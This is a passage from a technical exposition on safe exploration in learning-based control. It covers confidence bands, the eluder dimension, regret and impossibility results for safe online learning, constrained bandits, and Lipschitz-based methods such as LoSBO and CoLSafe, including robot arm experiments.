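$$\mathcal F_t = \Big\{ f \in \mathcal F_0 : \sum_{s<t} \big(f(x_s) - \hat z_s\big)^2 \le Q_T \Big\}.$$

The surviving functions form a band. Its lower limit $\ell_t(x)$ is the smallest value they take at $x$, and its upper limit $u_t(x)$ is the largest. An action $x$ belongs to the certified safe set if $\ell_t(x) \ge h$, so it is safe under every surviving function. It belongs to the possible set if $u_t(x) \ge h$, so it is safe under at least one.

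A standard online learning method, designed without regard to safety, now proposes an action from the possible set. Because this set contains every action that is really safe, the method can compete with the best of them. But the proposal may be unsafe, so a mapping $M$ converts it into a certified action, and the learner takes that one instead. (In general the proposal and its replacement are both probability distributions over actions.)

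With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true $g$ survives every round, because the squared error up to any round cannot exceed the total, which is at most $Q_T$. If $g$ survives, every certified action is safe, because $g(x) \ge \ell_t(x) \ge h$. This proof uses only realizability, a safe seed and a valid band. The learner therefore stays safe even if the class is enormous and the mapping is poor, although it may learn very little.

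### An example with four actions

Take $h = 0$ and four actions. The table gives three candidate constraint functions.

| Action | $g_1$ | $g_2$ | $g_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| 3 | −0.4 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Suppose first that the class is $\{g_1, g_2\}$ and the seed is action 0. Action 1 is certified before the learner tries it, because both functions are positive there. Action 2 may be safe but is not certified. Action 3 is unsafe under both functions, so the learner can rule it out.

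The two functions differ by 0.4 at action 0, so repeated trials of that action will tell them apart. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (Osband and Van Roy, 2014) gives a confidence set that shows how many trials this takes. For a class of $N$ functions and noise of scale $R$, the learner keeps every function whose squared difference from the best-fitting one, summed over the trials, is at most $8R^2\ln(N/\delta)$. The true function then stays in the set in every round with probability at least $1-2\delta$. With two functions, $R = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.025$, the limit is 1.40. Each trial of action 0 adds $0.4^2 = 0.16$ to the sum, so only one function remains after nine trials. With $R = 0.5$, this takes 55 trials. Action 2 then becomes certified if $g_1$ is the true function, and if $g_2$ is, the learner rules it out without trying it.

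Suppose the class is still $\{g_1, g_2\}$ but the true function is $g_3$, so realizability fails. Measurements at action 0 average 1.0, as $g_1$ predicts. After about nine trials the learner discards $g_2$, certifies action 2 and takes it, although its true value is −0.3. More trials of actions 0 and 1 beforehand would only have increased the learner's confidence in $g_1$, because $g_1$ and $g_3$ agree at both actions.

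Finally, let the class be $\{g_1, g_3\}$. Realizability and safety both hold. But the certified actions are 0 and 1, where the two functions are equal, so no safe trial can distinguish them. Action 2 therefore stays possible but is never certified, even if $g_1$ is true and the action is safe.

### The eluder dimension

As with SafeOpt, convergence also requires the band to shrink as measurements accumulate. The eluder dimension measures how long this can take. An action $x$ is $\varepsilon$-dependent on earlier actions $x_1,\dots,x_n$ if any two functions $f, f'$ in the class with

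$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(f(x_i) - f'(x_i)\big)^2} \le \varepsilon$$

also differ by at most $\varepsilon$ at $x$. In other words, functions that nearly agree on the earlier actions must nearly agree at $x$ as well. Otherwise $x$ is $\varepsilon$-independent of them, and a learner that has fitted all the earlier values could still be surprised there. The eluder dimension $\dim_E(\varepsilon)$ is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which, for some $\varepsilon' > \varepsilon$, each action is $\varepsilon'$-independent of those before it.

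The eluder dimension never exceeds the number of actions. For linear functions of $d$ variables it is of order $d\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, and for quadratic functions of $p$ features Osband and Van Roy bound it by a term of order $p^2$, up to logarithmic factors. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) reports that for functions in an RKHS it is equivalent to the information gain $\gamma_t$, which controls how quickly SafeOpt converges. The paper also proves that the eluder dimension can be exponentially large for some simple neural networks.

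A finite class has a finite eluder dimension, but the upper bound depends on the definition. Sridharan and Yoo state a bound of $|\mathcal F| - 1$. Li and colleagues prove that bound for a variant that compares each function with one fixed true function. For the definition above, which compares arbitrary pairs, they give the number of pairs, $|\mathcal F|(|\mathcal F|-1)/2$, as the bound and note that a class can reach it.

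The order in which a learner tries actions matters a great deal. Suppose a controller has $n$ gain settings, and $g$ equals 1 below some unknown setting and 0 from there on. The eluder dimension of this class of step functions is $n$, because a learner that moves up one setting at a time could meet the step at any setting. If failures were allowed, the learner could halve the range with each trial and find the step among 1,000 settings in about ten noise-free trials. A safe learner cannot jump to the middle of the range, and with $h = 0.5$ it cannot even move up by one setting, because the class always contains a function that drops at the next one.

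### The regret bound

Let $w_t(x) = u_t(x) - \ell_t(x)$ be the width of the band. Sridharan and Yoo's main theorem states that, with probability at least $1-3\delta$, every action is safe and, for every $\kappa > 0$,

$$\mathrm{Regret}_T \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} V_t(\kappa) + \kappa \inf_{\alpha>0}\Big\{\alpha T + \frac{20\,Q_T \dim_E(\alpha)}{\alpha}\Big\} + \mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{prop}}(T) + \sqrt{2T\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

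The last term allows for bad luck in the learner's random choice of actions. $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{prop}}(T)$ is the regret of the method that proposes actions, measured against the best action that stays in the possible set throughout. For many kinds of loss, this regret also grows only as $\sqrt T$.

The expression in braces bounds the total width of the band at the actions the learner takes. Trials with a width below $\alpha$ contribute at most $\alpha T$. To count the others, suppose that the width at a new action exceeds $\varepsilon$, so that two surviving functions differ there by more than $\varepsilon$. Each of them is close to the same forecasts, so their squared differences over all past trials add up to at most $4Q_T$. If the past trials contained many separate groups, each sufficient to fix the value at the new action to within $\varepsilon$, the two functions would have to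 differ by more than $\varepsilon^2$ in total square on every group. There can therefore be at most $4Q_T/\varepsilon^2$ such groups. On the other hand, a long enough list of actions must contain one that depends on many separate groups of earlier ones, because no sequence of independent actions is longer than the eluder dimension. Together these facts limit the number of trials with a width above $\varepsilon$ to

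$$\Big(\frac{4Q_T}{\varepsilon^2} + 1\Big)\dim_E(\varepsilon).$$

If $Q_T = 5$ and the eluder dimension stays at 10, the best choice of $\alpha$ makes the expression in braces $2\sqrt{1000\,T}$, or about $63\sqrt T$. Over a million rounds, that is about 0.06 per round. But losses lie between 0 and 1, so regret cannot exceed $T$, and with $\kappa = 1$ this term alone is larger than $T$ until about round 4,000. For an engineer limited to 100 flights, the theorem gives no useful bound on performance, although the safety guarantee applies from the first flight.

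The remaining term is new in Sridharan and Yoo's analysis:

$$V_t(\kappa) = \big(\text{extra loss of the certified replacement}\big) - \kappa\,\mathbb E\big[w_t(x_t)\big].$$

The extra loss is the expected loss of the action that $M$ returns minus that of the proposal, for the least favourable loss function. $V_t(\kappa)$ compares this extra loss, which the learner accepts to stay safe, with how much it can still learn from the trial. $M$ may return an action much worse than the proposal if the band is wide at that action, because bands cannot stay wide for long. If the extra loss is never more than $\kappa$ times the expected width of the band, $V_t(\kappa)$ is never positive and the first sum drops out.

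In the class $\{g_1, g_2\}$, the band at action 0 has width 0.4 while both functions survive. The extra loss is at most 1, so $\kappa = 2.5$ is enough. Sridharan and Yoo prove a general version for finitely many actions. If any two functions in $\mathcal F_0$ differ by at least $\Delta_0$ at some seed action, then $\kappa = 1/\Delta_0$ suffices. The mapping takes the action with the widest band until a single function is left, and after that it follows the proposals. (Their formula looks for the widest band among all actions, but the search has to be confined to certified ones for the mapping to be safe.)

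In the class $\{g_1, g_3\}$ the band has zero width at both certified actions, so $V_t(\kappa)$ equals the extra loss for every $\kappa$. Suppose actions 0 to 3 have losses 1, 0.6, 0 and 0 in every round, and $g_1$ is true. Every proposal will be action 2, and the best certified replacement is action 1, so the learner loses 0.6 per round forever. But the eluder dimension does not depend on which actions are safe to try, and for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.5 it is 1 for this class, as it is for $\{g_1, g_2\}$.

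### When safe learning is impossible

Sridharan and Yoo give a less artificial example of the same failure. Let $g(x) = w^\top x$, where $w$ is an unknown vector of length at most 1, let $h = 0$, and let the seed contain only the zero action. Since $g(0) = 0$ for every $w$, trying the zero action returns only noise. Any other action is unsafe for some $w$, so the learner must repeat the zero action forever, even though linear functions have a small eluder dimension and good forecasting methods exist for them. If the seed contains a small ball around zero and the threshold leaves some slack, the problem disappears and regret grows only as $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors.

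The difficulty comes from forbidding every violation. If the engineer only requires the total violation to grow more slowly than $T$, the learner can take the proposed actions directly and needs no mapping. Each proposal is safe under at least one surviving function, so it falls short of the threshold by at most the width of the band at that action, and the expression in braces bounds the sum of these widths. In the linear example, this learner would take some unsafe actions and learn $w$ from them.

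Their impossibility theorem shows that a condition on the mapping is unavoidable. It assumes no context, the same losses in every round, and a finite eluder dimension at every scale. It also assumes that each unsafe action has the same loss as the best safe one, so breaking the safety limit doesn't reduce the loss. Suppose that for some $\kappa > 0$ the average of $V_t(\kappa)$ over the rounds stays above a positive constant in the limit, whichever mapping the learner uses. Then no algorithm guaranteed to be safe in every round can have regret that grows more slowly than $T$.

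To prove this, Sridharan and Yoo consider a mapping that takes the best certified action if its loss is within $c$ of the best safe action's loss, and otherwise takes the certified action with the widest band. Under the assumption about $V_t$, for some $c > 0$ no certified action's loss ever comes that close, so the learner keeps measuring where the band is widest. Since the eluder dimension is finite, the band's width shrinks towards zero at every certified action. In the limit, these measurements determine $g$ exactly on the set $S^*$ of all actions that the learner ever certifies. But for each action outside $S^*$, the class contains a function that agrees with $g$ on $S^*$ and is below $h$ at that action.

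Any other learner given $S^*$ as its seed, along with the exact values of $g$ there, has more information than safe trials could provide, but it still cannot certify a new action. Every action it can take is worse than the best safe one by at least $c$, so its regret is at least $cT$. In the four-action example, $S^*$ is $\{0, 1\}$, the function that blocks expansion is $g_3$, and $c$ is 0.6.

The proof is complete for finite function classes. For infinite classes, it does not cover the borderline case in which an action might never be certified in any round, yet be safe under every function that survives all the rounds. The theorem is also asymptotic, so it gives no lower bound on regret after a fixed number of rounds, such as 1,000.

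SafeOpt's convergence theorem is consistent with this result because the two use different targets. SafeOpt's target is the best input that safe trials could ever certify, whereas Sridharan and Yoo compare the learner with the best of all safe actions. In the class $\{g_1, g_3\}$, a learner that settles on action 1 has converged by SafeOpt's standard but loses 0.6 per round by Sridharan and Yoo's. Convergence proofs for different models are comparable only if they use the same target.

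The requirements, and the way in which Gaussian process theory meets them, are as follows.

| Requirement | Needed for | How Gaussian process theory meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Realizability: the true $g$ belongs to the assumed class | Safety | $g$ has RKHS norm at most $B$, or is a random draw from the prior |
| A safe seed | Safety | It comes from outside the model |
| A valid confidence band | Safety | $\mu_{t-1} \pm \beta_t\sigma_{t-1}$ with a large enough $\beta_t$ |
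| A band that shrinks at a known rate where the learner measures | Convergence | The information gain grows slowly for smooth kernels |
| Safe trials that are informative about untried actions | Convergence | The kernel links neighbouring inputs, and the target excludes inputs that remain out of reach |

An engineer who assumes only a Lipschitz constant still assumes realizability, meaning that the true function belongs to the class of all functions that satisfy that bound. A larger class is more likely to contain the true function, but it also leaves more functions under which an untried action would be unsafe, so the certified set grows more slowly or not at all.

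### From the theorem to a usable algorithm

The general algorithm is mainly a proof device. The proof that a proposal method exists does not construct one. To find the best mapping, the learner would have to solve a min-max problem over distributions and pairs of functions in every round. The solution depends on $\kappa$, whose best value is known only in hindsight. Sridharan and Yoo suggest running a second learning algorithm that chooses $\kappa$ from powers of two, which adds regret of order $\sqrt{T\ln T}$. This does not affect safety, because every candidate mapping returns certified actions.

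Calculating the band may be an even greater obstacle. To compute $\ell_t(x)$, a program must find the lowest value at $x$ among all surviving functions. If it misses that value, the computed limit is too high and the certificate may be false. The minimization is easy for two functions and manageable for linear ones, but if it has many local minima, the program may be unable to confirm that it has found the lowest value.

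The assumption that the learner sees the loss of every action is also unrealistic for controller tuning. After a flight, the engineer knows how well the drone tracked its path only for the gain it used. Seeing only the loss of the chosen action is called bandit feedback. Sridharan and Yoo left this setting to future work, along with problems in which actions change the state of a system.

Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, handle bandit feedback with nonlinear reward and constraint functions, and their regret bound again depends on the eluder dimension. However, they relax the safety requirement. The learner chooses a probability distribution over actions, and only the average constraint value under that distribution has to meet the threshold. For example, suppose the average cost must not exceed $\tau = 0.2$, the known safe action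 costs 0.1, and an untried action might cost as much as 1. The learner may then take the untried action with probability $0.1/0.9$, or about 11%, because the average cost is 0.2 even if that action costs 1.

Mixing of this kind removes the obstacle behind the impossibility theorem, because the learner can now occasionally try any action directly. This works even when the actions are unrelated to one another. Pacchiano and colleagues point out that in that case no algorithm can meet the constraint with high probability for each action separately. But a guarantee on the average is of little use to an engineer if one trial in nine may destroy the drone. The weaker requirement makes more sense when a single bad outcome is tolerable, such as an app notification that annoys the user.

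Even with this relaxation, the safe action needs some margin. For $K$ unrelated actions, Pacchiano and colleagues prove that, in sufficiently long runs, every algorithm has a regret of at least

$$\max\Big(\frac{\sqrt{(K-1)T}}{27},\ \frac{1-r}{21\,m^2}\Big)$$

on some problem, where $r$ is the reward of the safe action and $m$ is the margin by which it clears the threshold. With $r = 0.5$, the second quantity is about 2.4 for a margin of 0.1 and about 240 for a margin of 0.01. The linear example with the zero action is the extreme case, in which the margin is zero.

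*Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (Hu, Simchi-Levi and Azizan, 2025) keeps the bandit feedback and the averaged constraint but removes the eluder dimension from the regret bound. Its algorithm satisfies the averaged constraint from the first round and has regret of order $\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors. In each round, the algorithm refits the cost function to all past data, retains the cost functions that are close to the fit, and chooses a distribution over actions whose average cost is acceptable under all of them.

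The main new assumption is that the class of cost functions is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the class also belongs to it. The individual functions need not be convex. The class must also have a small covering number, which is the number of functions needed to approximate all the others to a given accuracy. If the class has a tractable finite-dimensional description, the learner can then find the highest plausible cost by solving a convex optimization problem. This avoids the risk of missing the minimum and brings the method much closer to practical use.

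The title of Hu and colleagues' paper slightly overstates the safety result, since they show that their assumptions about the cost class already force its eluder dimension to be small. The gain is larger for rewards, where their comparison uses step functions with about $T^{1/4}$ possible positions for the step. The eluder dimension of that class grows with the number of positions, but the logarithm of its covering number barely grows. They also prove that a small covering number isn't enough for a non-convex cost class, even if the regression makes no error on the data. The learner can enlarge such a class to include all weighted averages of its functions, but the enlarged class may be too big for the guarantee to be useful.

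Published guarantees are narrower in reinforcement learning, where each action also affects the next state the learner faces. Osband and Van Roy extended the eluder dimension to this setting in 2014, without a safety constraint. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) adds one for constrained Markov decision processes (models of sequential decisions with a limit on cost) that have a linear structure. It proves that no episode violates the constraint and that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The learner starts with a known safe policy (a rule for choosing actions), which serves as the seed, and has to fall back on it only a logarithmic number of times. In *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the learner also follows a safe baseline policy in its first episodes, and the paper proves zero violation with probability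 at least $1-14\delta$. Its constraint limits the expected cost of an episode, so an individual episode can still exceed the limit.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023) handles cost functions that are linear or lie in an RKHS, without requiring known safe actions. In the linear case, the total violation grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes $K$, and a lower bound in the same paper shows that no algorithm can improve on that dependence on $K$. None of these three results guarantees safety at every step for a general function class.

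## Is a known limit on how fast the function changes enough?

For most function classes, it is hard to find the lowest value that a surviving function can take at an untried input. The class of all functions with a given Lipschitz constant $L$ is an exception. Suppose that the noise never exceeds $E$ in either direction. A reading $y_s$ at input $x_s$ then implies $g(x_s) \ge y_s - E$. Since $g$ falls by at most $L$ per unit of distance, it follows that

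$$g(x) \;\ge\; \ell_t(x) = \max_{s \le t}\big(y_s - E - L\,d(x_s,x)\big).$$

If $y_s - E$ exceeds the threshold $h$ by a margin $m$, every input within $m/L$ of $x_s$ is safe. In the SafeOpt drone example, a reading of 0.9 m from a sensor accurate to 0.1 m gives a lower limit of 0.8 m, so every gain within 0.15 units of the tested one is safe.

This is the highest possible lower limit that relies only on $L$ and $E$. The function $\ell_t$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ and agrees with every reading to within $E$, so it could be the true function. An input outside both the safe seed and every certified ball is therefore unsafe under at least one possible function.

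If $L$ and $E$ are correct, the limit holds with certainty at every input and in every round. There is no failure probability $\delta$ to divide among rounds, and the learner may choose its inputs by any rule.

### Using a Gaussian process only to guide the search

Fiedler and colleagues built LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization) on this certificate. After each trial, the algorithm adds the newly certified ball to the safe set. It otherwise works like SafeOpt, using a Gaussian process's band to find expanders and maximizers. If the band is wrong, the learner may waste trials, but it stays safe. The engineer can therefore set the multiplier $\beta$ to 2, change it during a run or re-estimate the length scale, any of which would invalidate SafeOpt's guarantee.

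The same proof covers noise limits that vary with the input or over time. It also works with other known limits on how far $g$ can fall over a given distance, such as one proportional to the square root of the distance.

If the noise can reach $\pm B_\epsilon$, then $E = B_\epsilon$ is enough for safety, but Fiedler and colleagues used $E = 2B_\epsilon$ in their experiments. With the smaller value, a safe input close to the threshold can produce a reading below it, and the engineer might respond with an unnecessary emergency stop. Doubling $E$ keeps the readings above the threshold too, but makes repeated trials less useful. If the noise is uniform and $E = B_\epsilon$, the highest of $n$ readings at one input, minus $E$, falls short of the true value by only $2B_\epsilon/(n+1)$ on average. With $E = 2B_\epsilon$, the shortfall is always at least $B_\epsilon$.

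In the experiment on 100 random functions of norm 10, LoSBO made no unsafe trials. It failed to start exploring in only 0.018% of runs, compared with about 30% for Real-β-SafeOpt with the correct norm. Its final performance of 90.90% was better than that of every version of SafeOpt tested, including the one with $\beta = 2$, which was not always safe. Fiedler and colleagues attribute LoSBO's advantage over Real-β-SafeOpt to its optimistic multiplier of 2. With a norm of 10, Real-β-SafeOpt needs a multiplier above 10 for safety.

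These results depend on a correct $L$. The researchers set $L$ to 1.1 times the steepest slope of each test function, which they computed on a fine grid. They tested Real-β-SafeOpt with norm bounds that were too low and too high, but did not test LoSBO with a wrong $L$. The experiment therefore shows how well LoSBO performs when the engineer knows the steepest slope, but not how much harm an error in that slope would do.

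LoSBO also has no convergence guarantee. SafeOpt's proof requires the same band to control both the search and the growth of the safe set, but LoSBO separates the two. If the Gaussian process wrongly gives an untried input near the boundary a low upper limit, the algorithm doesn't count that input as an expander and may never test it, even if a reading there would enlarge the safe set. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO sometimes fails to explore properly, although this didn't happen in their experiments. They argue, correctly, that the engineer can then adjust $\beta$ without risk, but the engineer would first have to notice that the search had stalled, which is difficult without knowing what lies beyond the safe set.

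LoSBO still needs a grid to find expanders. A second algorithm, LoS-GP-UCB, avoids the grid. The certified set is a union of balls, so the algorithm runs an ordinary gradient search in each ball for the highest value of $\mu_t(x) + \beta_t\sigma_t(x)$, then tries the best input found in any of them. The searches are independent and can run in parallel. On one-dimensional functions, LoS-GP-UCB did slightly worse than LoSBO but better than Real-β-SafeOpt. On test functions with two, six and ten inputs, Fiedler and colleagues compared it only with random search.

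### Averaging nearby trials

Normal noise has no upper limit, so no value of $E$ is certain to hold. Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost*, assume only that the noise is sub-Gaussian with a known scale $R$. Their algorithm, CoLSafe, doesn't use a Gaussian process even for the search. It estimates $g(x)$ by averaging the readings near $x$:

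$$\hat g_t(x) = \frac{\sum_{s\le t} K\big(d(x_s,x)/b\big)\,y_s}{\sum_{s\le t} K\big(d(x_s,x)/b\big)}.$$

This is the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, which E. A. Nadaraya and G. S. Watson published in 1964. Trials within the bandwidth $b$ count as near. The kernel $K$ sets their weights and is zero for all other trials. The simplest choice, the box kernel, gives every trial within $b$ the same weight. Unlike the kernel of a Gaussian process, $K$ doesn't define a space of functions to which $g$ must belong, so the estimator doesn't require a bound on a norm. It also doesn't require inverting a matrix, which takes most of the computation in a Gaussian process.

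The average has two sources of error. The nearby inputs have slightly different values of $g$, but each differs from $g(x)$ by at most $Lb$. This part of the error is the bias. The noise, on the other hand, partly cancels out. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, who adapt CoLSafe to moving systems, give a convenient form of the resulting band. For a box kernel with weight 1 and $n$ trials within distance $b$ of $x$, the band extends above and below the estimate by

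$$e_n = Lb + \frac{R\sqrt{1+n}}{n}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{2|D|\sqrt{1+n}}{\delta}}.$$

The band is valid for all inputs and all rounds at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The factor $2|D|$ accounts for the two functions and all the inputs, as in the Bayesian multiplier, and the square root inside the logarithm accounts for the rounds. The formula in the 2025 paper divides $\delta$ among the inputs but not among the functions, so with several functions the total failure probability could exceed $\delta$.

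The table below uses $L = 1$, $b = 0.05$, $R = 0.1$, 1,000 inputs and $\delta = 0.05$. It also shows how far the certificate extends if the estimate is 0.30 above the threshold.

| Trials within the bandwidth | Half-width of the band | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | none |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 400 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

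With 100 trials, the bias and the noise each contribute about 0.05 to the half-width. More trials reduce only the noise, so the half-width never falls below 0.05 at this bandwidth. The engineer can choose a smaller bandwidth, but then fewer trials count as near. If the trials are spread evenly over a two-dimensional space, halving the bandwidth leaves about 25 of the 100. The bias falls to 0.025, but the noise term rises to 0.10, so the band widens.

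The stated band is wider than necessary. The proof by Baumann and colleagues bounds each trial's contribution to the bias by $L$ times its distance from $x$, then replaces every distance with $b$. But the learner knows where it measured, so it could use the actual average distance. For trials spread evenly on both sides of $x$ along a line, this would halve the bound on the bias. For 100 trials at $x$ itself, with no others nearby, it would reduce the bound to zero.

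A hard limit on the noise is far more useful to the learner than a sub-Gaussian scale. If the engineer knew that the noise in this example always stayed within $\pm 0.1$, a single reading 0.30 above the threshold would certify a radius of 0.20. With only the sub-Gaussian scale, the engineer has to average 100 trials to certify the same radius.

### What CoLSafe guarantees

CoLSafe applies SafeOpt's rules for certified inputs, expanders and maximizers to the new band. A constraint can also be a vector whose length must stay above a threshold, such as the position of a robot's hand relative to an obstacle.

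The user chooses a target half-width $\bar e$, which must be larger than $Lb$. Baumann and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every trial is safe and the algorithm stops after finitely many trials, returning an input whose reward is within $2\bar e$ of SafeOpt's target $f^*_\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon = 2\bar e$. The Lipschitz constant therefore supports both safety and convergence if $D$ is finite. In the numerical example, $\bar e$ is about 0.10, so the algorithm can use an input to certify others only if that input's value is more than 0.20 above the threshold. The guarantee doesn't cover a better region that the learner could reach only through inputs with a smaller margin.

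In this example, an input with 100 nearby trials has a narrow enough band, so across the 1,000 inputs the learner will make at most $100 \times 1{,}000 = 100{,}000$ trials at inputs whose band is still too wide. Murali and colleagues use this kind of count and note that it is a worst case, because each trial also narrows the band at neighbouring inputs. If the 1,000 inputs lie along a line of length 1, at most 20 of them can be more than 0.05 apart from one another, which lowers the maximum to $100 \times 20 = 2{,}000$.

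### The robot arm experiments

Baumann and colleagues compared CoLSafe with SafeOpt on a Franka robot arm with seven joints, which had to reach a target position without hitting an obstacle. In simulation, the algorithms tuned two parameters over 410 episodes. CoLSafe certified a relatively large set of inputs after the first trial, and the set had stopped growing by about trial 60. SafeOpt's set grew more slowly but for longer, and eventually included inputs that CoLSafe could not certify. In the last round, SafeOpt took about an hour on a laptop to choose the next trial, compared with 12.3 seconds for CoLSafe.

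On the real arm, three parameters scaled the stiffness of the manufacturer's controller in three directions, from 0 to 1.2 times the original value in each. The manufacturer's setting was the safe seed. CoLSafe caused no failures in simulation or on the real arm, and on the real arm it improved the reward faster than SafeOpt.

The experiments don't show how sensitive CoLSafe is to the Lipschitz constant, because Baumann and colleagues kept $L$ at 1.75 and varied only the kernel and the bandwidth. Both made a considerable difference, with smaller bandwidths leading to faster improvement and the box kernel doing better than a Matérn kernel. The researchers warn that the comparison with SafeOpt depends on such settings and is hard to generalize.

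In the main simulation the bandwidth was 0.5, so $Lb = 0.875$. At that setting, the theorem allows the returned reward to fall short of the best reachable reward by more than 1.75, however many trials are run. The good performance on the arm is therefore mostly an empirical result.

### Where the Lipschitz constant could come from

Baumann et al. and Fiedler et al. both argue that a bound on the slope is more intuitive than a bound on the RKHS norm. A slope has units, such as metres of clearance per unit of gain, and an engineer can compare it with a simulation or a physical limit. Sometimes geometry gives the exact bound. The distance from a robot's hand to an obstacle can't change by more than one metre when the hand moves by one metre, so $L = 1$ if the inputs are hand positions. If the inputs are controller gains, $L$ also depends on the unknown dynamics, so geometry alone isn't enough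 to determine it.

Estimating $L$ from data is difficult for the same reason as estimating the norm. The steepest slope between two noise-free measurements is only a lower bound on $L$, because the function can be arbitrarily steep between measurements. An engineer could rule this out by assuming a limit on how quickly the slope changes, but would then have to justify that limit too. Noise can also make the estimate too high. Two readings taken 0.01 apart, each with an error of up to 0.1, can give a slope of 20 for a flat function.

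Methods for estimating $L$ have existed since at least 1973, when R. G. Strongin published one for global optimization. Fiedler and colleagues consider such methods unsuitable when no failure is acceptable. The learner has to run trials to estimate $L$, and those trials must already be safe.

A common remedy is to add a safety factor. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2017), in *Scalable synthesis of safety certificates from data with application to learning-based control*, suggest using twice the steepest slope found between data points in the region of interest. One of their examples contains the unknown term $-x^3$. If the data covered only the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, the steepest slope would be about 0.75 and the estimate about 1.5, but at $x = 2$ the true slope is 12. Wabersich and Zeilinger apply the rule only where the data are dense, which makes such an error less likely, but a safe explorer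 has to use its estimate at the edge of its data, where the rule is least reliable.

The function is often steepest at the edge of the safe region. In an example from Tokmak and colleagues, a system multiplies its distance from equilibrium by $a$ at every step. A controller that runs 1,000 times a second takes 10,000 steps in ten seconds, so a system that starts at distance 1 ends at distance $a^{10{,}000}$. The final distance changes by about 0.45 per unit of $a$ near $a = 0.999$, but by about 220 million near $a = 1.001$. If the final distance must stay below 0.5, a learner at $a = 0.999$ that uses a limit on the slope that holds at both settings can change $a$ by only about two billionths at a time. If it used the slope at $a = 0.999$ as the limit instead, it would certify settings at which the system is highly unstable.

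Measuring safety by the logarithm of the final distance can remove much of this problem. The logarithm is $10{,}000 \ln a$, whose slope is close to 10,000 at both settings, and the limit of 0.5 becomes about −0.69. With a Lipschitz constant of 10,010, one noise-free reading at $a = 0.999$ certifies almost every setting up to the true limit, which is about 0.99993. The sensor would have to measure very small distances accurately. The engineer would also have to know that the distance grows or shrinks exponentially, but control engineers often have this kind of knowledge and can use it before the first trial.

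Units matter for a similar reason. Suppose clearance changes by up to 2 m per unit of one gain and 0.1 m per unit of another. With a single constant of 2, steps in the second gain are one-twentieth as long as they could be, unless the engineer rescales that gain first. CoLSafe also uses one constant for the reward and all the constraints, so a steep reward function can make the safety certificates more conservative. Baumann and colleagues did this for simplicity and note that separate constants are possible. Murali and colleagues propose future work on local constants, which would allow longer steps where the function is flat.

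### How far beyond the data?

Wabersich and Zeilinger conclude that a learner relying on Lipschitz continuity alone can barely explore beyond its data. CoLSafe addresses a different problem, so its behaviour on the robot arm doesn't contradict this. Wabersich and Zeilinger study a system with partly unknown dynamics. From a fixed set of noise-free measurements, they look for an ellipsoidal region of states that a controller can prevent the system from leaving. Their certificate needs a measurement within a small distance of every relevant state, because the controller must cope with the worst possible behaviour everywhere on the region's boundary. The certified region therefore can't extend more than that distance beyond the area spanned by the data.

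The measurements may need to be very close together. In one example, every state is within 0.15 of a measurement and the estimated Lipschitz constant is about 6.02, so the certificate adds $0.15 \times 6.02 \approx 0.90$ to each measured value of the relevant term to allow for changes between measurements. In another example, a convoy of five vehicles includes two that the safety controller can't command. The acceleration of each of these two vehicles depends on two variables, both measured between −0.8 and 0.8. Every relevant state is within 0.013 of a measurement, and covering this square of values that densely takes at least 4,800 measurements.

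CoLSafe faces an easier task because each input is a complete controller setting, and one trial shows whether that setting is safe for a whole episode. The learner can also choose its next trial at the edge of the certified set. Each step beyond the data is still no longer than the margin divided by $L$, but many short steps can cover a large distance. The steps shrink with the margin, so the learner may stop before reaching the true boundary. SafeOpt's larger final set on the robot arm is consistent with Wabersich and Zeilinger's conclusion that a Gaussian process permits more exploration, although one comparison with particular settings is limited evidence.

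Wabersich and Zeilinger extend their certified region by adding a Gaussian process prior. In a simulation that began with measurements where both state variables were between −0.2 and 0.2, the safe region grew for about 2.5 seconds, and the safety controller overrode the learning algorithm three times. However, their band used a constant multiplier of 3, which doesn't guarantee safety for a whole run, and neither do the constants in SafeOpt implementations. Some of the extra exploration may therefore come from a weaker guarantee rather than better use of the data.

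The number of trials grows quickly with the number of inputs to tune. Suppose $g$ never exceeds the threshold by more than 0.2 and $L = 1$. Even a noise-free reading then certifies a ball of radius at most 0.2. Dividing the volume of a cube with sides of length 1 by the volume of one ball shows that certifying the whole cube takes at least 3 trials in one dimension, 8 in two, 30 in three, about 3,000 in six and 3.8 million in ten. These minimums apply to all algorithms that rely on the Lipschitz constant alone, since they cannot certify anything outside the balls. With noise, CoLSafe's worst-case count rises even faster, from the 2,000 trials along a line to at least 40,000 in a square and 800,000 in a cube, because at least $20^d$ inputs in $d$ dimensions can all be more than 0.05 apart.

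A learner that only has to find a good setting doesn't need to certify the whole cube. Given the right direction, it could cover a distance of 1 in five steps of 0.2, whatever the dimension. LoS-GP-UCB uses its Gaussian process to estimate that direction. A good estimate can save many trials, but finding a good setting then depends on the model again, even though safety does not.

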